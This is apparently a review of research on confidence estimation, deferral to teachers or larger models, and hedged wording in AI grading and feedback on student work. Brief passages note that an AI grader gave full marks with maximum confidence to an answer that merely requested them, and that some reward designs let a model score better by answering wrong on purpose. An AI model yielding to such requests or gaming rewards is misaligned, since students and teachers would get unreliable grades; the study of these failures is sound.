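Very few experiments have varied how confident a tutor sounds and then measured what students learned. The closest is *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the statistics chatbot study by the same team. It tested a chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed, because some learners stopped using the chatbot and rejecting a wrong answer does not by itself teach the right one. The researchers conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible and that learners need help staying engaged when they stop relying on the chatbot.

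In one test, users of a less wordy chatbot were better at spotting faulty logic, although they didn't consult other sources more often. Shorter answers may therefore make some errors easier to notice, even without added hedges.

A chatbot that always sounds uncertain can't show whether well-placed hedges help, because it hedges right and wrong answers alike. The fox experiment can't show this either, because its tutor made no mistakes. It also doesn't report learning results, because class cancellations kept many students from taking the final test. Saarland University's ongoing *Fallible AI tutoring* project is building a platform that varies a tutor's accuracy and expressed confidence. Researchers could use it to compare a tutor that sounds sure when it is wrong with one that makes the same mistakes but sounds doubtful.

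## Estimating confidence and holding back doubtful feedback

A feedback system that estimates its confidence in each comment can hedge only the doubtful ones, or hold them back until a teacher has checked them. Researchers call the second option deferral. Both options need a confidence estimate that is lower when the comment is likely to be wrong. Most research on such estimates concerns grading, because a mark or a yes-or-no verdict is easier to compare with a teacher's than a written comment is.

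### Three confidence estimates

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways to estimate the probability that a model's verdict is right, such as a "no" when asked whether the survey in the school uniforms essay supports the thesis.

Token-probability confidence adds up the probabilities of the different ways to write the verdict:

confidence = P("no") + P("No") + P("NO")

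If the model assigns these 55%, 18% and 2%, its confidence is 75%. Agreement comes from asking the same question several times, with some randomness in the output, and counting how often the most common verdict appears:

confidence = (answers with the most common verdict) / (all answers)

Four "no" answers out of five give 80%. For verbalized confidence, the prompt asks for a number c from 1 to 10, which the system converts to a scale from 0 to 1:

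confidence = (c − 1) / 9

An 8 becomes 78%.

The researchers tried all three methods on seven open models and about 22,800 student answers to science questions. Verbalized confidence was the best calibrated, with an average ECE of 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement and 0.235 for token probabilities. Agreement also took five times as much computation. It did poorly because a model that made a mistake usually repeated it. All five answers matched in 89.5% of cases, although the verdicts were right only 69 to 78% of the time.

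The table compares small models (4 to 20 billion parameters) with large ones (70 to 120 billion), using verbalized confidence. The last column is the share of grades a system could release automatically if at most 10% of them were allowed to be wrong.

| Questions | Model size | Accuracy | ECE | Releasable grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, long answers | Small | 72.4% | 0.162 | 0.5% |
| | Large | 74.2% | 0.150 | 3.8% |
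| School science, short answers | Small | 74.9% | 0.208 | 9.4% |
| | Large | 78.3% | 0.121 | 31.0% |
| Electronics, short answers | Small | 69.9% | 0.221 | 3.4% |
| | Large | 73.5% | 0.156 | 16.6% |

The large models were only 2 to 4 points more accurate than the small ones, but a system could release three to eight times as many of their grades. Size therefore seems to help more with identifying reliable grades than with grading. This advantage depends on how confidence is estimated, since the large models' token probabilities were worse calibrated than the small models' on two of the three sets. Even with the best large models, a system could release only 11 to 20% of grades at a 5% error limit.

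The ranking of the three methods isn't settled. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested one 20-billion-parameter model on school science answers. They found agreement the best calibrated (0.029, where lower is better), followed by verbalized confidence (0.051) and token probabilities (0.096). Unlike Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, they first corrected each estimate using human-marked answers. Token probabilities came last in both studies, probably because a model often reaches a verdict while reasoning, so the probability of its final word mostly measures how likely it is to repeat that verdict.

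Cong and colleagues also estimated how ambiguous each student answer was. They grouped answers with similar meanings and checked whether human markers had treated the answers in a group alike. If r is the share of a group that the markers accepted, then:

ambiguity = −[r log₂ r + (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)]

A group with half its answers accepted scores 1, the maximum, and a group with nine out of ten accepted scores 0.47. The researchers then trained a classifier to combine this measure with the three confidence estimates and the length of the answer. When they set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence, accuracy rose from 70% to about 90% on the rest. They trained the classifier on about 450 marked answers from the same pool as the test answers, and a teacher wouldn't have marked answers like these for a new assignment.

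### Correcting confidence with marked examples

Temperature scaling is a simpler way to use marked answers. Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, applied it to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that they had trained to grade:

1. For each answer, compute the model's log-probability s for every possible grade.
2. Divide these by a number T, the temperature, and turn them back into probabilities: P(grade) = exp(s / T) / (sum of exp(s / T) over all grades).
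3. Try values of T between 0.1 and 2.0 on teacher-marked answers, and keep the one that gives the lowest ECE.
4. Use that T on new answers, with the probability of the most likely grade as the confidence.

For example, a model might assign 2%, 8% and 90% to grades of 0, 1 and 2. A temperature of 2 changes these to 10%, 21% and 69%. The grade is still 2, but the confidence has fallen from 90% to 69%. A temperature below 1 would raise the confidence.

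The method cut the ECE from 0.27 to 0.09 on answers from a data mining course and from 0.10 to 0.05 on engineering answers. It made little difference on school science answers, where the ECE was already 0.09. The best temperatures were 0.34 for data mining, 1.82 for engineering and 1.17 for school science, so the grader had been underconfident in the first subject and overconfident in the other two. A correction fitted to one subject would therefore have made calibration worse in another.

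Temperature scaling can fail even within one course. In a follow-up paper, *CHiLLER*, Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026) found that a temperature fitted to earlier years of the data mining course left the model overconfident on the new exam. A teacher therefore has to mark some of the current answers first. Temperature scaling also barely changes which answers look most doubtful, so it can't fix a confidence estimate that doesn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

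### Training with the Brier score

Developers can also train a model to state better-calibrated confidence in the first place. Let p be the stated confidence, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score penalizes the squared gap between them:

penalty = (p − y)²

For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty depends on the confidence it states:

| Stated confidence | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
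|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.27 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

Stating 70% is best. At 95%, the model gains a little each time it is right but loses far more when it is wrong. In general, if q is the true probability of being right, then:

average penalty = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first part doesn't depend on the stated confidence, and the second is zero only when p equals q.

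The penalty has a loophole if used alone, because a model could avoid it entirely by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, closed it by adding a point for a correct answer:

reward = y − (p − y)²

A model that states its true probability q of being right earns q² on average. An answer with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.09, more than the 0 for a deliberately wrong one. But with a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, the same answer would earn −0.31 on average, so the model would do better to be wrong on purpose.

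Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's ECE was 0.37 when training rewarded only correct answers and 0.03 with the combined reward, while accuracy was about the same (63.0% and 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, the ECE was 0.40 before this training, 0.46 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. Rewarding only correct answers therefore made calibration on unfamiliar questions worse, and the combined reward improved it. However, an average gap of 21 points between confidence and accuracy is still large, and student essays are further from the training questions than these tests were.

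### Models that start out too confident

Training with calibration rewards can stall when a model's answers rarely include low stated confidence to begin with. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to math problems from three small reasoning models (Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B) in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and the wrong answers had high stated confidence too.

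Training of this kind rewards or penalizes only what the model generates, so it can't reinforce a confidence level that the model never states. The push towards each level is proportional to how often the model already states it:

push = (how often the model states this level) × (its average reward − the overall average reward)

Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem, but gives its confidence as 95% in 99 of 100 attempts and as 30% in the other one. The Brier penalty then pushes it towards 30% with a strength of about 0.004. If it gave 30% in half of its attempts, the push would be about 0.106, or 25 times as strong.

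Wang and colleagues saw this when they trained Qwen3 8B with the reward from Damani and colleagues. The model's ECE fell, but its confidence mostly moved from one high level to another and became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier one, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy is an extra round of training beforehand, which shows the model examples of low confidence. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a confidence target halfway between the success rate on that question and the answer's own result:

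target = 0.5 × (share of the 50 answers that were right) + 0.5 × y

If 30 of the 50 answers were right, each right answer got a target confidence of 80% and each wrong one 30%. The model learned confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones, and each confidence level appeared equally often in its training data. Starting from this model improved calibration and the separation of right from wrong answers with all five reward methods tested, while accuracy stayed about the same. As in most of this research, every question had an answer that software could check.

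### A failed experiment and a partial rescue

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* had the same shortage of low-confidence examples with an even smaller model, Gemma 3 4B. It aimed to teach the model to state in one attempt a confidence level that would otherwise take ten attempts to estimate. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of correct answers determined the confidence target, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten.

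The experiment was pre-registered, with its method and success criteria made public before it began. The plan limited the training set to questions for which the model's most common answer was right, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers. As a result, nearly all the remaining targets were high. Training lowered the AUROC of stated confidence from 0.554 to 0.509, close to the 0.5 of random guessing, and lowered accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The plan called for stopping at that point.

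A second, unplanned attempt used all 2,000 questions and raised the AUROC to 0.774. In a control run with the same targets randomly reassigned to different questions, the AUROC was 0.501, so the model had learned something about its own errors and not just a new format. But the model now gave a confidence of either 5% or 95% almost every time. When it gave 95%, it was right 77.1% of the time, so it was still overconfident by 18 points. When it gave 5%, it was right 22.3% of the time. Accuracy again fell by more than 7 points. On MMLU questions, which were not in the training data, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616.

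The ten answers themselves had an AUROC of 0.999, but this score came from counting correct answers, which requires an answer key. It doesn't measure how reliable agreement among samples is. A feedback system without a key can only count matching answers, and a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

Other estimates worked about as well without retraining the model. One, based on how evenly the model spread its probability over possible first words, had an AUROC of 0.701. Another, a simple classifier that used the model's internal activity, reached 0.837 at best. Neither makes the model's answers worse, but both require access to its internals. A school that runs an open small model on its own machine has that access, while a user of a commercial chatbot usually doesn't. A small model may therefore be easier to check than a large one, even if it states its confidence badly.

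### Setting a threshold

Once a system has a confidence estimate, deferral needs only a threshold. The system releases comments at or above it and sends the rest to a teacher or a larger model. One way to choose it is to compare the cost of a review with the cost of an error:

threshold = 1 − (cost of a review / cost of a released error)

If a review takes a teacher 3 minutes and a wrong comment wastes 15 minutes of a student's time, reviewing a comment saves time on average when the model's confidence in it is below 1 − 3/15, or 80%. This threshold works only if the confidence is well calibrated. A teacher who has time for 30 reviews can instead check the 30 comments with the lowest confidence, which only requires the confidence scores to rank the comments correctly.

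The CHiLLER study gives realistic figures for the trade-off. Its 7-billion-parameter grader marked 180 exam answers. In 12 of them, it was at least two marks away from the teacher's grade. The table scales its results up to 200 submissions and assumes that each review takes 3 minutes and catches any error:

| Confidence threshold | Sent to the teacher | Teacher time | Large errors released |
|---|---|---|---|
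| None (release everything) | 0 | 0 min | 13 |
| 45% | 21 | 63 min | 4 |
| 50% | 32 | 96 min | 3 |
| 60% | 59 | 177 min | 1 |
| Review everything | 200 | 600 min | 0 |

The first hour of reviewing is by far the most productive, catching one large error every 7 minutes. Raising the threshold from 45% to 60% takes about 35 minutes of reviewing for each additional large error, and finding the last one would take about seven hours. Small errors get through more easily, and at a threshold of 50%, about 27 of the 168 released grades would still be one mark off.

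These figures leave out the work needed to set the system up. Before the test, teachers had already marked 796 of the exam's 976 answers, and the researchers used these to train and calibrate the grader. At the 50% threshold, the number of answers the teacher no longer had to mark was only 151, or 15% of the exam. The savings would be greater in a larger course or with fewer marked examples.

A threshold also does not protect against manipulation. When an answer was just a request for full marks, a version of the grader with too little training on the course gave full marks with maximum confidence.

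### Deferral to teachers

*CHiL(L)Grader* measured the grader's agreement with teachers on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.8 is comparable to agreement between human markers. In the data mining course, the system kept 35% of the answers and agreed with the teachers at 0.88 on those, against 0.54 on the answers it deferred. In engineering, with a strict threshold, it kept 45% and agreed at 0.84. On the school science answers, where all the questions were new to the grader, agreement never rose above 0.76, although the abstract claims expert-level quality for all three datasets.

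Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, instead used the agreement between a model's repeated grades to decide which answers a human should review. They had three inexpensive models each grade 46 students' answers to 130 programming questions 20 times. They tuned the agreement threshold on the first assignment, using a measure that treats a missed error and an unnecessary review as equally bad, though a teacher might not. On that assignment, sending only the low-agreement answers to human graders would have saved them about half their time with GPT-4.1 nano and 86 to 90% with the two stronger models.

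The other four assignments were graded with a fixed threshold of 70% agreement, which was too low for the individual models and let many errors through. With human marks filled in for the deferred answers, accuracy was about 78% for GPT-4.1 nano, 87% for GPT-5 nano and 89% for gpt-oss-20b, compared with 91 to 95% for the human graders. Pooling the answers of all three models raised accuracy to 93%. Different models have different training data and objectives, so they may be less likely to make the same mistake. Disagreement among them would then be a better sign of error than one model's disagreement with itself. Varying the prompt's language or asking the model to act as a strict or lenient grader didn't help.

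The published version of *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review* (2026) adds results from a group of models including GPT-5, and suggests that such models might make human review of grades unnecessary. If so, deferral would matter mainly to schools that use small models, at least for programming questions with a detailed rubric.

### Deferral to a larger model

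Some doubtful cases can go to a larger model instead of a teacher. Jain and Rengarajan (2025) did this in *Emergent Wisdom at BEA 2025 Shared Task* when rating tutors' replies to students. Fast classifiers handled the clear cases and passed only the uncertain ones to a slower language model that reasoned step by step. This was 2.4 times as fast as sending every case to the language model.

The most detailed results come from Khan Academy, an educational nonprofit. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (Burleigh, 2026) used 2,100 decisions about whether high school students had shown understanding of a math concept in a conversation with a chatbot. A small model from each of three companies made each decision and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100. If the score was below a threshold, a larger model from the same company made the decision instead.

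| Small model | Accuracy | AUROC of stated confidence | Different confidence values used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.7% | 0.857 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 88.2% | 0.757 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89.5% | 0.678 | 3 |

Routing between Claude Haiku and Claude Opus 4.6 gave a kappa (agreement with human raters, corrected for chance) of 0.802. Haiku alone scored 0.783 and Opus alone 0.819, so routing closed about half the gap, and it cost 76% less than using Opus for everything. Routing also worked with GPT-5.4 nano. Gemini Flash-Lite gave nearly the same confidence every time, so no confidence threshold could close the gap to its larger counterpart. These small models were within 4 points of each other in accuracy, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model can flag its own errors.

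These results may be slightly optimistic because Burleigh chose and evaluated the thresholds on the same decisions. The companies don't disclose the models' sizes, so Haiku may be far larger than the 7-billion-parameter models that schools can run themselves. Its AUROC is well above the 0.57 to 0.59 that Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found for their small models.

The studies of deferral all used work that people had already marked, so they can't show how carefully teachers would read a stream of doubtful cases, or whether teachers would stop checking the comments the system releases.

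### Comments without a single right answer

A confidence estimate for a grade doesn't automatically apply to the comment that goes with it. Raikote and colleagues found that their trained grader predicted grades well but often wrote unreliable feedback, so they had to use a separate 14-billion-parameter model for the comments, which a teacher reviews before students see them. Their system's confidence estimate applies only to the grade, so a correct and confident "2 out of 3" can come with a false explanation of the missing mark.

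Comments also make several claims at once. If a comment makes three independent claims and each is 90% likely to be right, the chance that all three are right is 73%. A single confidence score for the whole comment doesn't show which claim to doubt. Agreement between repeated versions of a comment is also harder to interpret. Five versions written about the same essay might raise five different valid points, and a system that counted matches would treat this as extreme uncertainty.

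Teachers may disagree about whether a judgment is right, but the Brier score requires a y of 0 or 1 for each one. A model trained on one teacher's marks learns to predict that teacher's marks. Deferring a disputed case to a teacher doesn't settle it either, because that teacher can only add another opinion.

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (Daheim and Gurevych, 2026) examines this problem in math tutoring and in reviews of scientific papers, where experts often choose different but equally valid responses. It uses conformal prediction, which produces a set of options instead of a single one. A system might output "give a hint or ask a question", with a guarantee that such sets contain the right strategy at least 90% of the time. The standard guarantee assumes that each case has one right answer. When experts disagree, a version that learns from several experts'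 labels still works, but its guarantee drops from 90% to 80%. This version also needs several labels per example, which most teaching datasets don't have.

Models' confidence seems to partly reflect this disagreement. In Burleigh's study, three people judged every case, and all three small models were less confident when the judges were split. Haiku's average confidence fell from 91% to 83%. But the judges were unanimous in 90% of cases, and the study included only criteria on which they agreed well. Judges would probably disagree more often about comments on the strength of an argument.

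Another option is to have a second model check each comment before release. Qian and colleagues developed such a reviewer, and in *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025) they recommend that schools treat it as a safeguard rather than a guarantee and have people audit it regularly. Any such filter can also favor uninformative comments. Daheim and Gurevych found that rules designed to avoid the worst outcome sometimes lowered quality by selecting generic responses. "Consider adding more detail" is almost never wrong, so it would pass nearly any threshold, but it wouldn't tell the student that the survey is about the wrong question.

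## Adjusting the tone of automated feedback

A confidence estimate helps a student only if the system puts it into words that the student interprets correctly. According to *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026), people reason poorly with numerical probabilities and find words such as "may" and "likely" more natural, although printing a percentage beside each comment would be simpler. To produce such wording, a developer can, in increasing order of effort, add an instruction to the prompt, use a template, add a separate rewriting step or train the model further.

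### Three comments at three levels of confidence

Suppose a model makes three judgments about the school uniforms essay, and its confidence in each is well calibrated. The comments could read as follows:

| Confidence | Form | Judgment | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Statement | Your third paragraph makes the same point about cost as your first. | Cut one of them. |
| 70% | Reasoned suggestion | The survey probably does not support your thesis, because its questions are about school pride. | Compare its questions with your claim about bullying. |
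| 45% | Question | Does your conclusion answer the objection about self-expression, or only mention it? | Underline the sentence that answers it. If you can't find one, add one. |

The statement needs no hedge, since readers take unhedged wording as nearly certain. In the suggestion, "probably" conveys about 68%, and the reason lets the student check the criticism without having to trust the model. At 45%, the criticism is more likely to be wrong than right, so the comment should be a question that leaves both answers open rather than an assertion.

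A system that used one wording for all three judgments would get at least one of them badly wrong. The table shows the certainty conveyed minus the certainty deserved, in percentage points:

| Wording | 95% judgment | 70% judgment | 45% judgment | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All flat | 0 | +25 | +50 | +25 |
| All with "probably" | −27 | −2 | +23 | −2 |

Telling a model to be tentative lowers the certainty of right and wrong comments alike. If it adds "probably" to every comment, its level of certainty looks almost perfect on average, but the student would doubt a repetition that is almost certainly there and still take the weakest criticism too seriously.

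### Hedged judgments and firm next steps

Feedback should hedge its judgment, because that is what the confidence estimate measures. "Perhaps compare the survey's questions with your claim" hedges the suggested check instead, which makes the check sound optional and leaves unclear whether the survey is a problem.

When a model is unsure of a criticism, it should recommend a safer next step rather than soften its wording. Suppose it is 70% confident that a survey cited in a student's essay doesn't support the essay's claim. A student who followed its advice to delete the survey would lose good evidence three times in ten, however hedged the advice was. The model should instead firmly tell the student to compare the survey's questions with the claim, which takes a few minutes and is worth doing even if the criticism is wrong.

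Some advice includes a judgment. For example, "Moving this paragraph up would make the argument clearer" is a prediction about the effect on readers. If that prediction is uncertain, "would probably" is more accurate than "would."

### Prompt instructions

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) found that most models' hedges were poorly calibrated under default prompts, and that improving them required explicit instructions or fine-tuning.

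The simplest approach is to tell the model to hedge if it is uncertain. Yeh and colleagues tried this on five open models with 7 to 31 billion parameters and three sets of questions. They measured expected calibration error (ECE) from how certain the answers sounded. On two of the sets, the instruction lowered the average ECE by about 0.02 or less. On the third, MMLU, the average fell from 0.21 to 0.18, but the whole improvement came from the largest model, Gemma 4 31B, whose ECE dropped from 0.28 to 0.15. Gemma hardly changed on the other two sets, so this is weak evidence that larger models follow such an instruction better.

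More elaborate prompts do better. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, tested 16 models on ten sets of questions and scored how faithfully their wording reflected their own confidence:

faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over the claims in a response

A language model rated the decisiveness of each claim from 0 to 1. Confidence was the share of 20 further responses consistent with the claim. If a comment states two claims flatly (decisiveness 1), and the model's confidence in them is 0.95 and 0.55, the comment's faithfulness is 1 − (0.05 + 0.45) / 2 = 0.75.

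Generic requests to express uncertainty improved this score only marginally, and worked examples helped somewhat more. The researchers then had a language model write prompts that drew on human metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. These prompts told a model to reflect on how sure it was and to include that in its answer. They raised faithfulness by up to 61%, and human raters preferred the resulting responses in 83% of comparisons.

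The method needs no training and no access to the model's internals, so a teacher could use it with a commercial chatbot. However, it can't correct a model that makes the same mistake in all 20 responses, because an unhedged criticism then counts as perfectly faithful. Liu and colleagues also report that techniques for matching confidence to accuracy can make wording less faithful.

Other text in the prompt can also affect how a model expresses uncertainty. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), a paper on risk communication, cites a finding that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a user sounded anxious. If feedback works the same way, a worried student would get less information about how much to trust the feedback.

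### Course material in the prompt

A system can also search course material for relevant passages and add them to the prompt, which may change the tone of the feedback even without an instruction to do so. Zapata and colleagues compared two AI reviewers used in graduate education courses at an American university. The generic reviewer ran on GPT-3 and reviewed each student's text ten times, once per rubric criterion. The customized one ran on GPT-4 and could draw on a database of 35 million tokens of earlier student work and the instructors' publications.

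Six reviews from the generic reviewer and six from the customized one were analyzed with Appraisal Theory. The generic reviewer tended towards verdicts such as "The writer fails to provide a clear argument". The customized reviewer wrote that an essay "could benefit from" or "might benefit from" a change, and attributed more of its points to particular scholars.

This study did examine certainty, but it relied on a close reading of twelve reviews and did not check whether the comments were right. The customized reviewer also used a newer model, so the model rather than the course material may have changed the tone. The contrast is also less clear than the summary suggests, because the sample review from the generic system uses "could" in every suggestion.

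The customized reviewer softened its criticism but stated praise firmly, with phrases such as "This clearly demonstrates" and "The essay effectively". This is tactful but not calibrated, because models often praise weak work. The reviewer also turned tentative suggestions into firm next steps. In one review, it suggested that an essay "could be enriched" by more theory on topics such as the digital divide, then listed a discussion of that subject among its instructions. A student who follows the instruction makes a substantial revision based on a tentative judgment.

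### Templates

A template takes the choice of hedge away from the model. The system supplies a judgment, a reason and a confidence estimate, and fixed rules choose the sentence frame. For example:

- **85% or more:** [Judgment].
- **60 to 84%:** [Judgment with "probably"], because [reason].
- **Below 60%:** Does [passage] do [one thing], or [the other]?

The teacher can read every frame in advance, and a small model can fill the slots as long as its judgment and reason are usable. The main weakness is the jump between frames. If the model's confidence in a judgment rose from 84% to 85%, the wording would go from sounding 68% certain to sounding 95% certain. More frames would make the jumps smaller.

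The text in the slots can also contradict the frame's hedging. If the model fills in "the survey clearly does not support your thesis", the result contains "probably clearly", and the system has to remove one of the two words. Some comments won't fit any frame. When the template system tested by Coyne and colleagues should have withheld a comment, it usually filled in an unsuitable template instead.

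Yeh and colleagues' method rewrites the whole response. They also describe a related method that replaces single hedge words with better calibrated ones. That method doesn't account for how several cues in a sentence combine, or how the same word can sound more or less certain in different contexts.

### Rewriting with retrieved hedges

Retrieval-augmented linguistic calibration starts with a list of phrases that people use to express degrees of certainty, from "my random guess is" to "without a doubt". The researchers had language models generate the list. A 20-billion-parameter model then wrote 20 sentences using each phrase, about things the raters couldn't check, such as whether the neighbour is home. Three small models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each rated every sentence three times for how confident it sounded, which gave up to 180 ratings per phrase.

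The lexicon stores these ratings as a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 100% with two parameters, α and β:

mean = α / (α + β)

concentration = α + β

The mean is the certainty readers infer on average, and the concentration indicates how closely they agree. Two hedges could both have a mean of 70%, one distributed as Beta(14, 6) and the other as Beta(1.4, 0.6). Most readers of the first would infer a certainty between 60% and 80%. Readers of the second would infer values across almost the entire range, so the second hedge would be a poor choice for feedback.

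With the lexicon in place, the system handles each answer in four steps:

1. **Estimate confidence.** The model answers the question 20 times, and the system groups answers with the same meaning. If the largest group contains 14 of the 20, the confidence in that answer is Beta(14, 6).
2. **Correct the estimate.** Platt scaling, a relative of temperature scaling, adjusts the mean with two numbers, w and b, fitted to answers already marked right or wrong: corrected mean = σ(w × ln(mean / (1 − mean)) + b). The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) turns the result back into a probability. If w were 0.6 and b were −0.5, a mean of 70% would become 50%. The concentration stays at 20, which gives Beta(10, 10).
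3. **Retrieve hedges.** The system shortlists the 30 phrases with the closest means, then keeps the five whose whole distributions are most similar to the target.
4. **Rewrite.** A language model receives the original answer and the five phrases with their distributions. It rewrites the answer to convey that level of certainty without changing its meaning.

The researchers fitted the correction on 30% of each set of questions and tested the method on the rest. The table shows the ECE of the wording, averaged over the five models:

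| Questions | Original | Told to hedge | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reading comprehension) | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Without the retrieved phrases, the rewriting model had only the target distribution and had to choose its own hedges, and the certainty of its wording matched the target much less closely.

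Rewriting worked for small models too. On the reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B went from 0.31 to 0.12. The method was less successful at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of the wording rose only from 0.50 to 0.59 on the reading questions and from 0.51 to 0.64 on MMLU, so wrong answers often still sounded as certain as right ones. Much of the gain in calibration must have come from lowering certainty overall, since the original answers to the reading questions sounded 84% certain but only 56% were right.

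A correction fitted on one set of questions reduced the expected calibration error on the other two by 30 to 62%. But the models were overconfident on all three sets, unlike the grader that Raikote and colleagues tested, whose errors differed in direction between subjects.

Yeh and colleagues also measured how surprised readers would be to learn whether an answer was right. Their measure, faithfulness divergence, compares readers' belief before and after they find out:

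surprise = (α + β) × KL(belief after ‖ belief before)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. The multiplier penalizes a wrong answer more when readers agreed that it sounded certain. Rewriting lowered this score by 22% on MMLU and by 66% on the other two sets. The measure is awkward for teaching, though, because a misleading hedge scores better when readers interpret it inconsistently, even though it would leave two students with different impressions of the same comment.

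The results also rely on ratings from language models instead of human readers. The three small models that rated the hedges for the lexicon also rated the rewritten answers, so the method may be partly tuned to those raters. Their ratings correlated well with human ratings (rank correlation 0.85), but their instructions included human ratings of hedges from the same earlier study that provided the benchmark, and a direction to score unhedged sentences near 100.

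Nobody appears to have tried the method on student feedback. "Might" in a teacher's comment often signals politeness, so a lexicon built from sentences about neighbors and the weather could misjudge how students would read it. The rewriting model could also hedge the advice instead of the criticism. Sending it only the criticism, such as "The survey does not support your thesis", and adding the advice afterwards would be safer. Generating 20 versions of every comment also takes a lot of compute.

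### Training on preferred comments

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so the model needs no long prompt or second step for each comment. The developer uses examples of the desired wording to adjust the model's parameters so that such wording becomes more likely. This can teach the model to hedge. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a method that improved the calibration of hedges. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, a fine-tuned model's hedges were a better guide than numerical confidence to whether answers to a set of factual questions were correct. Neither result comes from feedback on student work.

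Research on fine-tuning for feedback has mostly aimed at quality. Woodrow, Koyejo and Piech (2025), in *Improving Generative AI Student Feedback*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on the choices of teaching assistants in a university probability course. For each student answer, a teaching assistant saw two suggested comments and could choose one, edit one or write their own. Each choice produced at least one pair of comments, one preferred and one passed over. After each assignment, the researchers retrained the model on about 1,400 examples, which took seven hours on three graphics cards.

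They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes this loss over the pairs:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(chosen now / chosen before) − ln(rejected now / rejected before)])

"Chosen now" is the probability the model assigns to the chosen comment during training, and "chosen before" is its probability before training. β is a constant that controls how far the model can move from its starting point. If β is 0.25, and training doubles the probability of the chosen comment and halves that of the rejected one, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.53. The formula has no term for certainty, so the model becomes more tentative only if the assistants tend to choose tentative comments.

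In a blind comparison, ten current and former course staff preferred the small trained model's comments 56.8% of the time and GPT-4o's 40.2% of the time. They rated the small model's comments as more insightful and described some of GPT-4o's as generic or harsh. GPT-4o had first listed what was notable in each answer, so the small model did not have to judge the students' work alone. During the course, the assistants wrote their own comments in 49 to 71% of cases.

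The study also had GPT-4o rate the comments' assertiveness, a measure that combined certainty with specificity. "Good job" counted as timid and "Nice use of the complement rule" as assertive, although neither contains a hedge. The two models scored about equally, but GPT-4o's comments were seven times as likely as the trained model's to be inaccurate. If equal scores meant equal certainty, the trained model would be less over-authoritative, because it made fewer mistakes. Woodrow and colleagues also treat assertiveness as desirable, so even an appropriate "probably" could have lowered a comment's score.

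### Training small models for programming feedback

In *Reinforcement Learning for Programming Feedback*, Koutcheme, Dainese and Hellas (2025) replaced the teaching assistants with a language model. They trained Llama 3.2 1B and SmolLM2 1.7B to explain one bug in a beginner's Python program and give a hint. Both models were first trained to imitate comments by GPT-4o mini. GPT-4o mini then scored competing comments on seven criteria, including accuracy, clarity and whether the hint gave away the solution, and the small models were trained to favor the higher-scoring ones. The competing comments came from three medium-sized models and GPT-4o mini in one version of the training, and from the small model itself in the other.

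According to a panel of three LLM judges, the share of accurate explanations rose as follows:

| Model | Before training | After imitation | Best result after preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 20.7% | 60.6% | 69.5% |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 29.5% | 53.6% | 73.0% |

These percentages are probably too high. One of the researchers checked 40 comments by hand and found that only about half of the explanations the judges had called accurate really were. The ranking of the methods is more reliable, since the differences between the untrained and trained models are large.

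None of the seven criteria covered certainty, and two features of the training could have made the feedback more over-authoritative. All the programs contained errors, so the models never learned to withhold criticism when a program is correct. When two of a small model's own comments tied, the training favored the one whose wording overlapped more with GPT-4o mini's. The judges rated 98.7% of GPT-4o mini's explanations accurate, which would justify unhedged wording. If the trained Llama model copied that wording, it would overstate its reliability by about 25 percentage points, even using the judges' generous figure for its accuracy.

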